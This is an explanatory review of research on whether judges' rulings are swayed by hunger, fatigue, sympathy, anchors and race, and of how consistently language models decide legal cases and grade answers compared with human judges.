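Glöckner therefore also simulated a judge who cannot guess the length of the next case and stops only after a case has run over the limit. The decline disappeared. A smaller decline of about 15 percentage points reappeared when he made similar rulings slightly more likely to follow each other and left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original graph did. The case that runs over the limit is more likely to be a long, favourable one, so leaving it out makes the end of the session look harsher.

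The result also depends on how much case lengths vary. In the real hearings, the standard deviation was about 5 minutes, not 2. Glöckner reports similar results from a second version with more realistic lengths, in which a few cases run very long. But with his settings for that version, a case that fits into the last five minutes would have about a 28% chance of being favourable, and that chance would never fall below 25%, however little time was left. Planning alone would then produce a much gentler decline, apart from chance variation in the few cases at the end of long sessions.

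Glöckner acknowledges other mismatches between his simulation and the real data. Real sessions started at 65%, while simulated ones started at 45%. The first session of the day also started high, although a board is unlikely to have carried a case over from the day before. The real decline was also smoother than the simulated one. He estimates that time planning could explain a fall of 15 to 45 percentage points.

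### Is the effect too large to be depletion?

Critics also doubt that mental depletion could have such a large effect. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% is equivalent to a difference of 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. He cites a review of laboratory experiments in which the average effect of depletion was estimated at between −0.10 and 0.25, and a later test by 23 laboratories in which the effect was 0.04 and not statistically significant.

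On the same scale, an effect of 0.25 would reduce a prisoner's chance from 65% to about 54%, and an effect of 0.04 to about 63%. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argued that if hunger affected people as strongly as the parole figures imply, we would notice some disorder every day just before lunch.

This is a good reason to doubt that depletion explains the whole decline, but a weaker reason to doubt the decline itself, which could have several causes. Glöckner concedes that a morning of parole hearings may be more tiring than a short laboratory task.

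Daljord and colleagues reproduced the decline using the original data, then tested depletion in another way. If granting parole takes more mental effort than refusing it, a judge should be less likely to grant a request just after granting one than just after refusing one. The data did not show this pattern. Danziger and colleagues had already checked whether judges had a daily quota of favourable rulings, and found that a judge who had ruled favourably more often earlier in the day was more likely to do so again.

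Daljord and colleagues could firmly reject the depletion theory when they assumed that depletion worked the same way for every judge, but for only some judges when they let it differ between them. They conclude that this kind of depletion has little support, though a more general kind of fatigue might fit the data.

Their test has a weakness. Strong cases may have arrived together, for instance from the same lawyer, so one favourable ruling would tend to follow another, which could hide any depletion. But then the order of cases would not have been random, which would be a larger problem for the original study.

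### New data from the same parole system

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful recent evidence. It uses newly collected data from the same parole system, covering 804 rulings on 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008. Two of the four researchers, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication.

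Success rates fell again, but only from about 60% to about 30%. After adjusting for the judge, the prisoner's record and other factors, Meier and colleagues found that each later place in a session reduced the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. A prisoner heard fifth instead of first would lose about 5.5 points, and one heard eleventh about 14.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were right that prisoners who came later were less likely to have a lawyer, the only one of 12 characteristics that differed clearly with a prisoner's place in the session. But the decline in favorable rulings remained when Meier and colleagues compared prisoners with the same legal representation, and adjusting for the prison made little difference. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that the decline was caused mainly by judges aiming for a certain session length.

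It is still unclear how the order of cases was set. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service arranged the cases at random, though late vans and lawyers could change the order. According to the original study, the order depended on when lawyers arrived. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's interviewees said cases were grouped by prison, with unrepresented prisoners last. These accounts may each be partly true, but only the first describes a random order.

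The data on reoffending give another reason for caution. Meier and colleagues used a prisoner's place in the session to estimate that parole reduces the chance of returning to prison by 64 percentage points for prisoners whose release depended on when the judge heard them.

For that to be true, at least 64% of those prisoners would have to return to prison if refused parole, but only about 50% of the prisoners who served their full terms returned. Prisoners whose release depended on timing may be unusual, and the margin of error is wide, from roughly 13 to 115 points. But the estimate would also be too large if riskier prisoners tended to be heard later, and that would explain some of the refusals too.

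The decline has appeared in two sets of rulings, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. The more recent estimates are a better guide to its size than the famous fall to nearly zero. Fatigue may be part of the cause, but neither data set can rule out every other difference between early and late cases, and neither tests the effect of hunger.

### Sleep, heat, football and streaks

Meier and colleagues cite several other studies of extraneous factors. Some report that judges rule more harshly after losing sleep to a clock change, on hot days, and after their college football team loses. Others report that judges are more lenient on a defendant's birthday and give longer sentences to defendants who share the judge's first initial.

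Holger Spamann, a law professor at Harvard, reanalysed the data on clock changes and sentencing and on temperature and asylum decisions. He challenged both results, so neither can safely be used as an example of how judges behave.

Some of the findings also conflict. Meier and colleagues mention a study by Ori Plonsky and others in which asylum judges, who decided up to five cases a day, were less likely to grant asylum to earlier applicants, the reverse of the Israeli pattern. A study of judges in Pakistan and India reported that fasting during Ramadan made them more lenient, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hungry judges refuse more requests.

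Studies of streaks conflict in a similar way. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue reported that judges can commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one result the opposite is due. A judge who had just granted several requests would be more likely to refuse the next. But in the Israeli data, favourable rulings made another favourable ruling more likely.

Hunger and fatigue may affect rulings differently in different courts, since asylum hearings have little in common with parole hearings and a Ramadan fast differs from a late lunch. But if researchers can count either harsher or more lenient rulings as a sign of hunger or fatigue, almost any result will seem to support their hypothesis.

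Evidence from outside the courts makes it plausible that fatigue has some effect on rulings. Daljord and colleagues cite research in which patients with later medical appointments were less likely to get cancer screening and more likely to get antibiotics or opioids. Meier and colleagues cite a study in which voters were more likely to choose the status quo after making more decisions on the same ballot.

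| Claim | Data | Reported effect | Main challenge | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole judges grant fewer requests as a session goes on | 1,112 Israeli rulings on 50 days | Fall from 65% to nearly zero | Order of cases, time planning | Decline reproduced, cause disputed |
| The same claim, tested with new data | 804 Israeli rulings on 82 days | Fall from 60% to about 30% | Fewer prisoners with lawyers later in a session | Probably real, but no independent replication |
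| Granting parole depletes a judge more than refusing it | The original 1,112 rulings | None in the predicted direction | Favourable rulings tended to follow each other | Little support |
| Judges short of sleep are harsher | Sentences around clock changes | Harsher rulings | Spamann's reanalysis | Disputed |
| Judges are less lenient on hot days | US asylum decisions | Fewer grants | Spamann's reanalysis | Disputed |
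| Asylum judges treat earlier and later applicants differently | Judges with up to five cases a day | Earlier applicants less likely to win | Opposite of the parole pattern | Unexplained |

### Why striking results are common in this field

Studies of extraneous factors often have less data than they seem to. The original parole study has 1,112 rulings, but they come from only eight judges and 50 days. A judge's bad mood one morning, or a group of weak cases from one prison, would affect many rulings at once. Studies of weather and sport have a similar problem, even with many thousands of cases. Everyone in a city has the same weather on a given day, so another hundred cases from that day add little information about the effect of heat.

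Researchers can also choose from many possible influences, such as meals, sleep, temperature, football, birthdays or initials, and for each one they must decide which cases to include and which hours or days to compare. Suppose they test 20 influences that have no effect, each with the usual 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A reader who sees only the significant result can't tell that the researchers ran 19 other tests.

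Selective publication can exaggerate real effects too. Imagine that hot weather reduces grant rates by 2 percentage points, and that each study estimates this with a standard error of 3 points. An estimated reduction is statistically significant only if it is at least 5.9 points, almost three times the true effect. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate of the reduction will be too large. Glöckner cites a project that repeated published psychology experiments. The original effects were on average twice as large as those in the repeats.

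The problem is worse when a finding makes a good story. Critics had long summed up legal realism as the claim that justice depends on what the judge ate for breakfast, and the parole study seemed to provide evidence for it. A parole board could test the claim properly by randomizing the order of each day's cases, setting break times in advance and publishing the results whatever they were.

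## Do sympathy, race and irrelevant numbers sway judges?

In an experiment, researchers can give every judge the same case and change one detail at random, which they can't do when they study how meals or the weather affect real cases. Such experiments suggest that an unlikeable defendant or an arbitrary number can sway judges, although the most striking result comes from a very small sample. Most of the evidence on race comes from court records instead. The main difficulty with those records is separating what judges do from what police and prosecutors did earlier.

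### Two generals, one case

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 32 US federal judges to decide an appeal at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a United Nations court. The defendant, the most senior officer in his country's army, had supplied an armed group in neighbouring Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and officers, knowing that the group was attacking civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes. His help was not "specifically directed" at the crimes, and the only question on appeal was whether the offence requires that it be.

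The law was open to argument. Spamann and Klöhn based their case on that of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general whom the tribunal convicted in 2011 and acquitted on appeal in 2013.

The experiment used a two-by-two design, varying two things at random. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and joined a reconciliation commission after he retired. The others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who led a nationalist party and told the court he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Remorse can properly affect a sentence, but it has no bearing on whether someone committed a crime.

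Each judge also received one of two earlier rulings by the same tribunal. One held that aiding and abetting requires acts specifically directed at a crime, which favoured acquittal, and the other rejected that requirement, which favoured conviction. Neither ruling was strictly binding, because the facts differed and the remarks on this point were arguably dicta, meaning the tribunal did not need them to decide the case.

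Each judge had 50 minutes and an iPad. The briefs and the agreed facts were short, but the trial judgment, the precedent and the tribunal's statute came to more than 50,000 words, so the judges had to choose what to read. They then voted and wrote brief reasons.

The judges' votes, listed in the study's *Online Appendix* (2026), depended more on the defendant than on the precedent. Law professors surveyed about the study expected the opposite.

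| Convictions upheld | Precedent favoured acquittal | Precedent favoured conviction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Both defendants | 9 of 14 (64%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

### What can 32 judges show?

The 45-point gap between the defendants is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 75 points.

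Three judges also wrote reasons that support the opposite of their recorded vote, so they probably pressed the wrong button. Another wrote only that there was not enough time to form a judgment. With the three votes corrected and the fourth judge left out, 9 of 16 convictions were upheld for Horvat and 14 of 15 for Vuković, a gap of 37 percentage points. The p-value on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, rises from about 0.01 for the recorded votes to about 0.04.

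With so few judges, only a gap of about 34 points or more would be statistically significant. If the true gap were 10 points, any significant result in the expected direction would be more than three times the true size. Published studies of hot weather are likely to exaggerate its effect for the same reason.

The result for precedent is even less certain. Judges upheld the conviction slightly less often when the precedent favoured conviction, but the margin of error is about 34 points either way, so the experiment cannot rule out a fairly large effect in the expected direction. One version of the prosecution's brief also contained a misprint, saying in one place that the favourable precedent "required" specific direction when it had rejected that requirement. Judging by the written reasons, the misprint misled none of the judges.

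It is also unclear what the judges were reacting to, because Horvat and Vuković differ in nationality, politics and remorse. The prosecution brief also has an extra closing paragraph against Vuković, and the defence brief has one for Horvat. Some of the gap might come from these extra paragraphs.

### The same case in seven countries

Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. A journal published the study as *Judges in the Lab* (2021). Judges upheld Vuković's conviction 9 percentage points more often than Horvat's (p = 0.06).

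This is a much better estimate of the effect than the original 45 points, but it isn't an independent replication, because 29 of the 299 judges come from the first experiment. Their gap was so large that they account for over a third of the average gap. Among the other 270 judges, the gap was probably about 6 points.

Outside the United States, some judges received a third, much stronger precedent, the tribunal's acquittal of Perišić with the names changed. Its facts were identical to those of the case before them, so following precedent meant acquitting. Yet judges who read it upheld the conviction only 6 percentage points less often than judges who read the ruling that favoured conviction (p = 0.16). In India, every judge who read the acquittal upheld the conviction.

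Spamann and colleagues conclude that the effect of precedent is at most a little greater than that of sympathy, but their data are also consistent with a larger effect. At the upper end of the margin of error, the odds of upholding the conviction would be four times as high with the favourable precedent as with the disguised acquittal. That could mean a substantial rise, from 78% to 93%. The crimes were also so grave that judges upheld 81% of the convictions overall, which left little room for anything else to raise the rate.

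### Does sympathy matter in an ordinary case?

One objection is that American judges rarely handle war crimes, and they may fall back on their feelings when they have less than an hour to learn an unfamiliar area of law. One of the 32 judges wrote that the outcome "could have been completely different" with the usual amount of time.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, preregistered a study in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. With only 61 judges, the study could have missed a small effect, but probably not one of 45 points. Sympathy may matter more when the defendant is a notorious general than when he is an ordinary driver, or the first experiment may have overstated its effect.

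Other experiments suggest that sympathy has some effect. Spamann and colleagues list several earlier studies in which it swayed judges, including *Heart Versus Head* (2015), which notes that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about the parties. Those studies used short case summaries and did not ask for reasons, so they show less about how judges behave when they must justify a decision.

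In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the war crimes case to 91 students at elite American law schools. Unlike the judges, who had more legal training, the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. So did GPT-4o, a language model that Posner and Saran (2025) tested on the same case in *Judge AI*. Experiments on students are therefore a poor guide to how judges decide, perhaps because students treat a case as an exercise in applying rules, while judges are used to asking who deserves to win.

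Judges do seem to resist political bias better than other people when deciding legal questions. *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?* compared 253 judges with 800 members of the public. Both groups were divided along cultural lines on subjects such as climate change and marijuana. The results best fitted the theory that legal training and experience protect judges from politically biased reasoning, but only on legal questions.

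### Irrelevant numbers

A number can pull a judge's estimate towards it even if it carries no information, which psychologists call anchoring. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested this in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006). German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and then rolled a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. They were told to treat the total as the prosecutor's demand in months. Those who rolled a 3 gave an average sentence of about 5.3 months, and those who rolled a 9 gave about 7.8. The gap between the average sentences was about 40% of the 6-month gap between the demands.

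Because the participants rolled the dice themselves, they had no reason to think the number was a hint about the right sentence. But the task was not very realistic. In related experiments, Englich and her colleagues gave German judges a four-page description of a rape case and about 15 minutes to choose a sentence. Spamann and colleagues object that a German judge would sentence someone only after determining guilt at a full trial. By then the judge would know far more about the case, and an irrelevant number might matter less.

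Spamann and colleagues also tested anchoring. After the judges had voted, they read about two real sentences for war crimes and chose a prison term for the defendant. The instructions included an arbitrary figure of 10, 25 or 40 years, which in most countries appeared only as an example of how to write the answer.

The judges who saw 40 years gave sentences about 3 years longer on average than those who saw 10, and the estimated difference in the median sentence was nearly 7 years. These shifts are about 10% and 22% of the difference between the anchors, well below the figure for the dice. The two real sentences may have weakened the effect by giving the judges better information. But some judges may also have taken the example as a sign of what sentences were normal, which would be reasonable in a court they didn't know.

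Anchors matter in practice because judges regularly get numbers from prosecutors, defence lawyers and sentencing guidelines. Most of these numbers are meant to influence the sentence. The experiments show that a number with no legal meaning can affect judges' decisions, but not how much weight a judge should give to a prosecutor's sincere request.

### Is a racial gap the judge's doing?

African Americans make up roughly 40% of the US prison population, about three times their share of the general population, according to *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making* (2017). Judges did not necessarily cause this disparity, because police decide whom to arrest and prosecutors decide what to charge before a case reaches court.

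Comparing defendants with the same charge and criminal record does not solve the problem. If police stop Black men more often, two men who have behaved identically may have different records. If prosecutors charge Black defendants more severely, two men facing the same charge may have done different things.

Random assignment allows a cleaner comparison, because all the judges in a court receive cases from the same police and prosecutors. Suppose judge A imprisons 40% of white defendants and 50% of Black defendants, while judge B imprisons 40% and 60%. Earlier discrimination by police or prosecutors should affect both caseloads equally, so it cannot explain why B's racial gap is 10 points wider.

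David Abrams, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used this approach in *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?* (2012), a study of felony cases in Cook County, which includes Chicago. On average, judges imprisoned 51% of Black defendants and 38% of white defendants. This gap varied more between judges than it did in simulations of chance alone. It was 18 percentage points wider for a judge at the 90th percentile than for one at the 10th. The researchers found no such variation in the length of prison sentences.

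This is pattern noise, and it shows that race affects at least some judges' decisions, directly or through something associated with race. But it doesn't show how much of the average 13-point gap comes from judges. In the example, A might be fair and B biased against Black defendants, both might be biased, or B might be fair and A too lenient towards Black defendants. Cohen and Yang's comparison of Republican and Democratic appointees has the same limitation.

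### Comparing defendants who would behave alike

To measure the average bias as well, researchers need a standard for how judges should treat each defendant. For bail decisions, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull base that standard on how defendants would behave if released. They ask how differently judges treat Black and white defendants who would behave the same way.

In a hypothetical court, judges release 90% of defendants who would behave well and 50% of those who would misbehave, whatever their race. If 20% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants would misbehave, the judges will release 82% of white defendants (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50) and 78% of Black defendants (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50). This 4-point gap arises even though the judges treat people who would behave alike equally. If the actual gap were 12 points, the other 8 would come from treating such people unequally.

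Arnold and colleagues estimate each group's overall rate of misconduct from the records of lenient judges, who release nearly everyone. They use these estimates to attribute two-thirds of New York City's gap to judges.

Their definition of discrimination is broad enough to include a judge who pays no attention to race but jails people with unstable housing, if Black defendants more often have unstable housing and it doesn't predict misconduct. Police behaviour can also distort the measure of misconduct. If police are quicker to arrest Black defendants who are awaiting trial, those defendants will look riskier than they are, and some of the judges' unequal treatment will look justified. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that criminal justice data in general reflect existing biases in this way.

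### Do judges favour their own group?

Another approach is to compare judges from different groups. Suppose Hindu judges acquit 20% of Hindu defendants and 16% of Muslim ones, while Muslim judges acquit 22% and 18%. Muslim judges are more lenient overall, and both groups acquit Muslim defendants less often, but neither group favours its own. In-group bias would make the two gaps differ, but here both are 4 points.

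*In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (2025), by Elliott Ash, Sam Asher and colleagues, used about 5 million criminal cases to test whether judges favour defendants of their own religion or sex. They found almost no effect, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but small average effects. They found some favouritism when the judge and defendant shared a rare surname, which may indicate the same caste, but such matches are too uncommon to affect many cases.

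The null finding is valuable because the study is large enough that a lack of data is unlikely to explain it. But it does not prove that Indian courts are fair to Muslims or women. If Hindu and Muslim judges shared a prejudice against Muslim defendants, the comparison would not detect it, just as it does not reflect the 4-point gap in the example.

Some judges can also be biased even when the average bias across all judges is near zero. Yoresh and Zou (2026) report in *The lifecycle of judicial bias* that judges who work with biased colleagues become 3.2 percentage points less likely to acquit defendants of another religion, and that the effect lasts for more than a year. If they are right, judges can pick up bias from one another, so it is not a fixed trait of each judge.

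### What written reasons leave out

Courts usually expect judges to explain their decisions, partly so that others can check them. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, 29 of the 32 judges gave substantive reasons. They wrote about the statute, the precedent, the general's knowledge of the crimes and the danger of making all military aid a crime. None gave the defendant's nationality or politics as a reason. One mentioned Horvat's remorse, but only to dismiss it.

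Twenty of the judges discussed the precedent they had read, and ten followed it. Several who wanted to uphold Vuković's conviction dismissed the unfavourable ruling as dicta or said that the defence had quoted it out of context. Another judge in Vuković's case had the favourable ruling and conceded that it was also dicta, but thought it "should be transformed into decisional law". Each position is defensible, and the favourable ruling did discuss the question at much greater length. But when a judge can reasonably follow a precedent or set it aside, he or she can write a sound opinion for either result.

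The judges' opinions appear to leave out a factor that affected many of their votes. Thirteen of the 15 judges in Vuković's case upheld the conviction. Only about six would have done so at the rate in Horvat's case. If the gap is real and the defendant's character swayed no judge in the opposite direction, it decided the votes of about seven of the 13, but the opinions don't show which seven.

The judges may have believed the reasons they gave. A judge who dislikes a defendant may find the prosecution's arguments more convincing and then sincerely report that those arguments were decisive. The same could happen to a judge who finds it easier to believe that a decision was careless because they know it turned out badly.

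Written reasons are still useful for catching other errors. They revealed the three votes that judges had probably entered by mistake, and they let an appeals court see whether a judge has misread a statute or overlooked a fact. But an opinion can be legally sound even if the judge would have ruled the other way for a more likeable defendant. Detecting this requires comparing judges who received the same case with different defendants, because a judge who has already decided the case with Vuković as the defendant cannot come to it fresh with Horvat.

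## Do language models judge more consistently than people?

Unlike a judge, a language model can decide the same case again in a new session with no memory of its first ruling. In experiments that give models and judges the same case, the models' rulings have varied less and followed the written law more closely. But on close calls between two good answers, small models have disagreed about as often as people do, and models that agree with each other can still be wrong.

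Some institutions already rely on such tools. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a 2026 lecture by Eric Posner, mentions an AI arbitration platform from the American Arbitration Association and surveys in which most federal judges report some use of AI.

### The war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which ruled like the law students, following the precedent and ignoring the general's character. They then tried different prompts to make it rule more like the judges, but none worked. They call GPT-4o a "formalist judge", one that applies the legal rules and disregards everything else.

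The students' results make it harder to say whether the model or the judges did better. Posner and Saran point out that most people would consider students unqualified to be judges, so a model that rules like a student may be a worse judge even though it follows the law more faithfully.

### The car accident

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the same two researchers gave GPT-5 the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, GPT-5 followed the law in 100% of its decisions, while the judges followed it in 52% of theirs.

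These figures show how often the decision-maker chose the state law that the experimenters considered correct. A French news report, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, describes the test. Each judge had to imagine sitting in Wyoming or South Dakota and decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to the accident. Wyoming's firm rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's looser standard is to apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived. If two Nebraskans crashed in Kansas, the expected answer was therefore Kansas law in Wyoming and Nebraska law in South Dakota.

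A score of about 50% doesn't show that the judges chose at random, even though flipping a coin between two possible answers would produce the same score. Klerman and Spamann found that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident. If every judge had done this in both states, they would have scored 100% in Wyoming and 0% in South Dakota, or about 50% overall, without ever disagreeing with each other.

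The judges' overall rate of 52% probably reflects some bias as well as noise. The case had eight versions, which varied the court, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic. In two versions, every judge followed the law. If the eight groups of judges were about equal in size, only about 36% followed it in the other six, which is below the 50% expected from random answers. With seven or eight judges in each group, this could be chance, but it could also mean that many judges shared a preference for the answer that counted as wrong.

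### Mistakes or good judgment?

*Silicon Formalism* defines an error as "a departure from the law", according to a passage that readers quoted on the forum Hacker News. The passage adds that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a loose standard may just be using the discretion it allows. Posner and Saran go further and suggest that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad result. In his lecture, Posner asked whether his audience would want law students to be judges.

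This is a good argument for discretion in general, but the car accident experiment gives it little support. The judges didn't favour the more sympathetic party, as they might have if they had been correcting unjust results. They also departed from Wyoming's rule, which leaves little room for discretion. The University of Chicago Law School reports that the judges occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, so some of the departures were mistakes.

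The experiment can't rule out that the judges were still choosing whichever state's law they thought better, because Wyoming and South Dakota differ both in which law they favour and in how firmly they tell judges to apply it. In the war crimes case, the judges' votes did follow the defendant's character, which was irrelevant to his guilt.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) is a much larger study, covering about 50,000 decisions in six experiments with short written cases. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges. The models' decisions were far less noisy than the people's. But unlike the models, people balanced the rule against the justice of the particular case. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to do justice, they disregarded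 the law. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat more flexible.

The models' consistency therefore depends on everyone using the same instructions. If one court told a model to follow the law and another told it to do justice, the same model might give opposite rulings on identical cases because the people writing the prompts, rather than the judges, disagreed.

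Posner and Saran suggest that the models' training explains their formalism. Models learn from judicial opinions and textbooks, which present judges as following the law, but opinions don't always give the real reasons for a decision. The judges' opinions from the war crimes experiment, for instance, would give a model little evidence that the general's character had swayed any votes.

### One model is not 61 judges

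Running GPT-5 repeatedly on the same case measures only occasion noise. Each of the 61 judges decided once, so their results also include level and pattern noise. A fairer comparison would be between the judges and several models, and Computertrends gives results for seven.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
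| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

By Fischman's method, two of these models drawn at random would disagree in at least about 25% of cases, because the average difference between two models' rates is about 25 points. For the judges, we can calculate a maximum. If they all agreed in two of the eight versions and 36% followed the law in the rest, two judges drawn at random would disagree in at most 0.75 × 2 × 0.36 × 0.64, or about 35% of cases. The judges' figure is rough because the groups were small, but it is not clear that a model chosen at random from this list would have been more consistent than a federal judge chosen at random.

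Courts don't have to choose a model at random. The newest models in the table did best, and two courts that both used GPT-5 would have agreed every time.

However, GPT-5's training data may have included the study, as one reader on Hacker News suspected. Klerman and Spamann published it in 2022, three years before OpenAI released GPT-5. In early tests for *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found that models had memorised older, well-known cases, so they used only recent ones.

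Models also seem less consistent when the question has no clear answer. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes how a scholar named Chen put more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, including historical questions about the meaning of legal texts. She concluded that their answers were arbitrary and inconsistent over time.

### A tidy file is not a trial

The experiments also left much of a judge's work out of the models' task. In the war crimes case, GPT-4o received summaries of the trial court's opinion and the statute, according to a commentary that Rapoport wrote with a federal judge. Spamann and Klöhn's judges had to search through more than 50,000 words of material. Another reader on Hacker News objected that the judges in the car accident case worked without the clerks who would normally research such a technical question.

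In a real trial, someone has to establish the facts before anyone can apply the law. Raina and colleagues instead gave GPT-5.4 the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases as the Court had written them after hearing both sides. Even these accounts could omit something important. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about photocopies and printouts sent to a prisoner, GPT-5.4's answer suggested that the authorities had acted unlawfully, partly because a lower Turkish court had said so. Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned that ruling, and the two sides no longer disputed the point, but their agreement was in submissions that GPT-5.4 was not given.

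Some cases would remain hard even with a complete file. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, 2026), Eric Alston and William Lehr argue that judging cannot be reduced to computation when the law rests on contested values. Their examples are new situations that the law did not anticipate, standards too vague to settle a case even when the facts are clear, and choices between values that have no common measure. The car accident experiment largely avoids these problems because the experimenters had decided on the right answer in advance. But Alston and Lehr's argument does not show that models would be less consistent than people in such cases, since human judges disagree about them too.

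### Asking the same model twice

LLM judges are language models that score or rule on a text, an answer or an action. AI developers use most of them to rank other models' answers and to help train new models, rather than to decide lawsuits. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested how often such a judge changes its verdict.

Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions. Each model judged each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. This is occasion noise, since only the order of the two answers changed between runs.

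The average combines two very different groups of questions. On 14 questions, only 2.9% of verdicts differed from the usual one, but on the other 15, 23.6% did. On questions of ethics, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts never changed, while 27% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from its usual ones.

If there are only two possible verdicts, two runs will agree about 79% of the time on average, not 86%. When a share f of verdicts differ from the usual one, the probability of agreement is 1 − 2f(1 − f), which is about 94% for the consistent questions and 64% for the others.

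The two models' usual verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 questions (76%). Because each usual verdict comes from 50 runs, most of the occasion noise has averaged out, so the mismatches mainly reflect lasting differences between the models. On three questions, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner, which suggests the models have different thresholds for calling a tie. Most of the other mismatches are probably pattern noise, because the models weighed the merits of the answers differently.

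It is unclear whether people are more consistent. Yagubyan cites two earlier projects in which human evaluators agreed 81% and 66% of the time, though on other material. Yagubyan also chose answers of nearly equal quality, which makes disagreement more likely. Both models are small, old and from one company, so newer ones may be more consistent.

Making the models less random reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. At a "temperature" of zero, which makes a model pick its most probable next word, 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's still differed from the usual one. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the usual verdict in 5 of 20 comparisons. Two evaluators who use the same model with different prompts may therefore get different verdicts on the same case.

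### Grading an answer against a written standard

Raina and colleagues tested something closer to judging whether an AI system has complied with a written specification. In freedom of expression cases, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 wrote assessments of such cases, and six graders compared them with this four-step test and with the Court's own reasoning. Three graders were senior law students, and the other three were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

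In the table, kappa and alpha measure agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1. This alpha is different from the one Auerbach and Sobel use. The correlations show how closely each model's scores followed the students' average.

| What the graders assessed | Agreement among students | Agreement among models | Models compared with students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each step appears | 97% (kappa 0.14) | Not reported | 96–98% agreement |
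| How thorough each step is | Alpha 0.09 | Alpha 0.41 | Correlation 0.16–0.33 |
| Whether the whole answer is concise | Alpha 0.11 | Alpha 0.08 | Correlation 0.23–0.28 |

The models agreed with each other more than the students did about thoroughness, but not about conciseness. Graders in both groups mostly agreed on whether a step was present, partly because GPT-5.4 rarely left one out. They agreed much less on how good something was. A specification such as "state the legal basis" is therefore likely to produce more agreement than one such as "be concise".

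The students and the models also differed on which step was weakest. The students saw the most serious problems in the fourth step, which requires weighing the restriction against the reasons for it, while the models tended to give their lowest marks to the third.

Some of the differences between the models were level noise. On a five-point scale for conciseness, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored answers 0.44 points above the students' average and Claude Opus 4.7 scored them 0.54 below it, a gap of almost one point. Despite their different standards, all six graders ranked the three prompts used with GPT-5.4 in the same order.

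Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are reliable but not a valid substitute for human graders. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The students' alpha is low mainly because their scores varied so little, with nearly everything getting a 4 or a 5. Their thoroughness scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time.

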